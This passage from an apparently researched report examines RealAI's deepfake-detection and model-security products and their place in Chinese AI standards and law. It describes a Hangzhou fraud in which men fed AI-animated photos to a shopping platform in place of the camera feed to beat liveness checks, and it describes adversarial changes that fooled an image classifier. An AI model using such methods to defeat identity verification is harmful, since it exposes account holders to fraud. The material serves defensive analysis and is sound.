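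The public has less protection. China's National Anti-Fraud Center app can check AI content, but users have to upload the file themselves, so it can't warn them during a video call. 京报网 reported that some companies were developing automatic warnings for phones, though most were still working out arrangements with phone makers.

### The Hangzhou face-verification case

A court case in Hangzhou shows why an identity check needs more than a deepfake detector. Two men, identified only by the surnames Zhang and Wang, collected photographs, phone numbers and identity details from a foreign social media app. They used AI to turn the photographs into videos of people nodding and blinking, then used phone software to feed the videos to a shopping platform in place of the camera's picture. According to 人民网's commentary *“AI盗脸”案暴露平台核验代差* (2026), they got into nearly 30 accounts and sold personal information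 from them. They also passed identity checks for other people for a fee. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered them to apologize publicly and pay 5,857 yuan in damages.

The platform's liveness check relied on prescribed movements, and the fake videos showed those movements. A good deepfake detector might have found flaws in the picture. But the attackers had also replaced the camera feed, so the platform could have checked whether the video came from the phone's camera. That check doesn't depend on how realistic the fake is, so it can work even against fakes from a new generator.

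This is difficult in practice. Fudan University researcher Zhang Xiaohan told 央广网 that cheap phones and phones with their built-in restrictions removed can't guarantee that nobody has tampered with the data (*能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！*, 2026). Platforms may also be unable to run a complex check on every login. An employee of a large bank told 央广网 that the bank's system may examine image noise, lighting, texture and depth as well as the customer's movements.

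Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If a detector misses 20% of fakes, a camera check misses 10% of replaced feeds, and the failures are unrelated, 2% of attacks would get past both. An attacker who fully controls the phone may defeat the camera check every time, in which case 20% of attacks would get past both.

Zhang Xiaohan advised users to turn on a second form of verification, such as a code sent to their phone. That would stop an attacker who has only the user's face and password. It would give less protection to the victims Yang described to 京报网, whose phones already contained a program for stealing those codes.

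## What part do the products play in China's rules and standards for trustworthy AI?

RealAI presents both products as steps towards "third-generation AI", an aim it took from its chief scientist, Zhang Bo. The idea began as an argument about how machines learn.

### Zhang Bo's argument

In *迈向第三代人工智能*, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) divide the history of AI into generations. The first used knowledge that people wrote down as rules. Its leading example was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People could follow these programs' reasoning, but the programs could only handle well-defined problems with complete information. The second generation, deep learning, learns from data and produced the Go program AlphaGo.

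Their case against relying on deep learning alone starts with what training does. From all the functions f that a network can represent, training picks the one with the lowest average loss on the examples:

f* = arg min E[loss(f(x), y)]

With a huge number of complete, error-free examples, f* would approach the true relation between x and y. But real data are incomplete and noisy, so a network can do well on average and still fail badly on inputs unlike its examples. In one of the team's tests, a network recognised a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After ten rounds of changes to the picture, too small for people to notice, the network labelled it a dog with 99.99% confidence.

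The paper also identifies what the network learns as a cause. One part of a bird classifier responded most strongly to a fragment of a bird's head rather than to anything that defines a bird. It also responded to similar fragments in pictures of people, horses and beer bottles.

Third-generation AI would combine the two approaches, using both knowledge and data. Zhang, Zhu and Su sketch two ways to do this. One links a symbolic reasoning system to a perception system. The other uses only a deep network and builds knowledge into it, for example through Bayesian methods. In a 2020 interview with 看看新闻Knews, Zhang Bo made the same criticism of deep learning more bluntly, calling it very unsafe and very easy to deceive.

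The diagnosis has held up better than the early defences. ADP, which trains several varied models together, did badly against some attacks in the 2020 robustness benchmark, though Zhang, Zhu and Su, whose team developed it, present it as an effective way to make a network more robust. They acknowledge that later attacks soon broke many defences, and give this as a reason to look for a new kind of AI.

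RealAI's products only partly fit the theory. The Bayesian detector that Tian Tian described in 2026 is close to the second route, but adversarial training and the retraining behind RealSafe-R1 are not, because both just add examples to the training data. The term "third-generation" describes RealAI's goals better than it describes how the products work.

At the DeepReal launch in 2021, Tian used the theory to make a commercial argument. 马 reported Tian's view that the industry was moving from rapid growth to "high-quality development", that demand was rising in complex, valuable fields such as finance and medicine, and that security problems had become the bottleneck. On this view, a bank or hospital needs security before it can use AI at all, so it can hardly do without a security supplier. Tian made a similar case to government, warning about forged evidence and disinformation.

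Others without RealAI's stake agree with part of this. RealAI was not among the 20 organisations that wrote *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）*, a white paper from the national committee for information security standards. In it, 姚, 上官 and colleagues (2023) conclude that unreliable models still hold back self-driving cars and fully automated surgery. They add that courts and lenders hesitate to use AI because nobody can explain its decisions. Neither RealSafe nor DeepReal is known to explain such decisions, which is a different task from defending a model against attack.

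### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "security" or "safety". In English, AI security usually means protecting a system from attackers, while AI safety means keeping the system from causing harm, even when nobody attacks it. The American research centre CSET used both words to introduce its translation of CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, although the English title uses only "security".

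Chinese policy documents use the word even more broadly. 姚 and colleagues start with confidentiality and resistance to attack, then add reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy. They also include threats to "ideological security", such as a chatbot trained abroad whose output conflicts with China's political views.

RealSafe is mainly a security product, because its tests assume an attacker. The RealSafe-R1 language models come closer to safety, since they refuse harmful requests whether or not the user has disguised them. DeepReal protects people and institutions from someone else's misuse of AI, which the Chinese term *anquan* also covers. Neither product is designed to test whether an AI system has harmful goals of its own or would resist human control, which is what many English-speaking researchers mean by AI safety.

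魏, 魏 and colleagues (2020) make a similar distinction in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）*, a framework for companies that concentrates on weaknesses inside AI systems and leaves misuse mainly to law and regulation. The framework therefore applies mainly to the kind of testing RealSafe does and less to DeepReal's deepfake detection, although it does include a chapter on protection against deepfakes.

### What the law requires

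Chinese law gives companies clearer reasons to detect deepfakes than to test a model's robustness. Since January 2020, rules on online audio and video have required platforms to use technology that can identify inauthentic recordings. The rules also require security assessments, prominent labels and a way to correct rumours, as 魏 and colleagues note.

The deep synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers must use software or staff to check what users put in and what comes out. They must label material that could mislead the public, such as face swaps, and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. A company that supplies a tool for generating or editing faces or voices must also assess the tool's security or hire a professional body to do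 so.

That last duty could bring work to a company like RealAI, but the provisions don't specify a test against adversarial examples or require banks to install deepfake detectors for their face checks. The labelling duty had some effect, according to RealAI's Xiao Zihao, who told 新民周刊 in 2023 that quite a few websites had begun to mark AI-generated content.

The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. Services that generate content must add labels that people can see or hear, along with a hidden label in the file's metadata (the information stored with a file about its origin). Platforms that distribute the file must then check it:

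- If the metadata identify the file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so.
- If they don't, but the user declares it, the platform warns that the file may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it marks the file as suspected.

Only the last case calls for a detector like DeepReal. Reading metadata takes little computing power and doesn't require analysing the picture, but a fraudster can remove the label or use a tool that never adds one. The measures set no minimum accuracy for finding other traces, so a platform could comply with a much weaker detector. A bank or court also needs more certainty than "suspected" implies.

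The main rules for language models are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023. 贾 explains in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment. In February 2024 the standards committee published a technical document with requirements for training data, models and safeguards. It isn't mandatory, but companies and regulators can use its specific requirements for testing.

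Under the document, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The largest RealSafe-R1 model met neither target on XSTest, but that test uses different questions, so the result doesn't show that the model would fail a Chinese assessment. The result still illustrates why a supplier can't pass such an assessment just by making a model refuse more questions.

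An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the state to stronger monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI risks, but doesn't prescribe a robustness test or a deepfake detector. That month, the standards committee published a draft guide to the security of AI applications (2026) for comment.

### RealAI's part in writing standards

RealAI helped draft the national standard closest to RealSafe's work. *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (Shangguan, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a draft of the standard, included procedures for assessing how vulnerable an algorithm is to attack. It listed RealAI third among the drafting organisations, after Beijing CESI Technology and Tsinghua University. The individual drafters included Su Hang, a co-author of the third-generation AI paper, and Dong Yinpeng,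 who led the 2020 robustness benchmark.

The government issued the final version in August 2023 as GB/T 42888-2023, and it took effect the following March. 姚 and colleagues had described it as China's first national standard on AI security. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2023) lists RealAI and its vice president, Tang Jiayu, among its drafters. Neither version records who wrote which part, so RealAI's influence on the tests is unknown.

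"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, not a mandatory one. Companies can use SAMR's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023) to assess their own algorithms, and regulators can use it as a reference, according to its stated scope. A company can therefore follow the standard without hiring RealAI or any other outside tester.

RealAI was earlier one of five organisations supporting the 2020 framework, listed first, ahead of Baidu and Tencent. A research institute under the industry ministry led the work, and Tang, Xiao and Dong were all in the writing group. The framework names RealSafe as a commercial platform for testing computer-vision models and mentions RealAI's deepfake detection service alongside Baidu's. The framework came out in December 2020, so RealAI was offering such a service at least seven months before it launched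 DeepReal.

RealAI is absent from some later documents, including the Sichuan cyberspace security association's *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025), a local industry standard on algorithm security. The association's drafting notes (2025) describe a chapter on tests using adversarial attacks, the field in which RealAI became known.

| Document | Date | Status | RealAI among the drafters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security framework | December 2020 | Advice to companies | Yes, first of 5 supporting organisations |
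| Machine-learning standard, draft | July 2021 | Draft for comment | Yes, 3rd of 18 |
| AI standards white paper | May 2023 | Background and proposals | No |
| Machine-learning standard, final | August 2023 | Recommended | Yes, 6th of 34 |
| Sichuan association standard | November 2025 | Voluntary | No |
| Guide to AI applications | January 2026 | Draft for comment | Not named, but the list ends with "and others" |

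It is unclear whether RealAI helped write GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that followed the 2024 document on generative AI. RealAI's role in industry alliances is also undocumented. The 2020 framework cites a code of conduct from China's main AI industry alliance but doesn't connect RealAI with the code.

### Who should run the tests?

At the 2021 launch, Tang advised regulators to set up specialist teams to detect deepfakes, because ordinary content moderators could no longer spot them by eye. These teams would have to keep upgrading their tools as forgers changed their methods.

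After the Hangzhou face-verification case, Wei Jiaqi, a senior expert at the security company Tianyi Security, made a more detailed proposal, which 崔 (2026) reported in *“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*. Wei said assessments should cover the newest generators, unknown forgery methods and combinations of attacks, as well as known attack samples. Wei wanted regulators to set stricter requirements for riskier services and to have companies share new attack samples. Companies would also keep attacking their own face-verification systems and turn real cases into new tests.

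This would address the main weakness in the published figures for DeepReal, which don't show how well it handles unfamiliar fakes. But two of Wei's proposals are in tension. Once everyone has an attack sample, suppliers can train on it, and it no longer tests how their products handle unfamiliar attacks. An assessor could avoid this by making fakes with ten new generators, sharing the samples from seven and keeping the rest secret for the test. After the results came out, the assessor could release the secret samples and replace them with fakes from new generators.

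One objection to proposals like Tang's is that the companies recommending tests also sell them. RealAI helped write a framework that names its own product, then helped draft a standard for the kind of assessment it offers. If regulators set up specialist teams that need constant upgrades, companies like RealAI could sell them those upgrades. The same objection applies to Wei, who also works for a security company.

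The best argument for letting vendors help write standards is that few people know how to attack AI systems well, and a standard written without them would probably be too easy to pass. The 2020 framework describes a shortage of mature products and a pressing need for trained staff, but RealAI and other companies with products to sell helped write that assessment. Better evidence that the Tsinghua group had rare skills is its team's win in the defence contest at a 2017 international competition on adversarial attacks, in which more than 100 teams took part.

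The 34 organisations behind the final standard also had competing interests. SenseTime and Megvii sell face recognition, so they had reason to resist tests that would make their products look weak. Other companies, like RealAI, have written guidance for their own markets. Employees of the financial technology company Ant wrote a 2024 international guideline on testing language models, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms*.

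RealAI's expertise justifies letting it help design a test, but not letting it judge its own products or certify a model it has been paid to harden. 魏 and colleagues describe assessment by independent bodies as an alternative to self-assessment, and such a body could use RealAI's attacks while doing the scoring itself. The argument that few organisations have this expertise has also weakened since 2020, as more have learned to run these tests.

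### Other suppliers

FlagSafe, a security platform for large models, is a new source of tests. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released it in May 2026 with Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and several other institutions. taibo.cn's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) lists three areas: attacking models, defending them and examining how they work inside. The first two overlap with RealAI's red teaming and guardrails.

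Ant released SingProbe, a free guardrail, in September 2026. It reuses calculations the main model has already made rather than relying on a second model. As the answer appears, SingProbe keeps scoring the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk that the model is making things up. The application can then stop or restart the answer before the user has seen all of it.

智东西 reported that SingProbe works with 29 open models. In Ant's own tests on one of its models, SingProbe added less than 0.5% to the computation needed to generate text. It detected unsafe answers better than the public alternatives that Ant chose for comparison, and roughly matched them at detecting invented information. RealAI has published no comparable figures for its guardrails.

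SingProbe needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet can't install it. That company would still need an external filter, so it remains a possible customer for RealAI.
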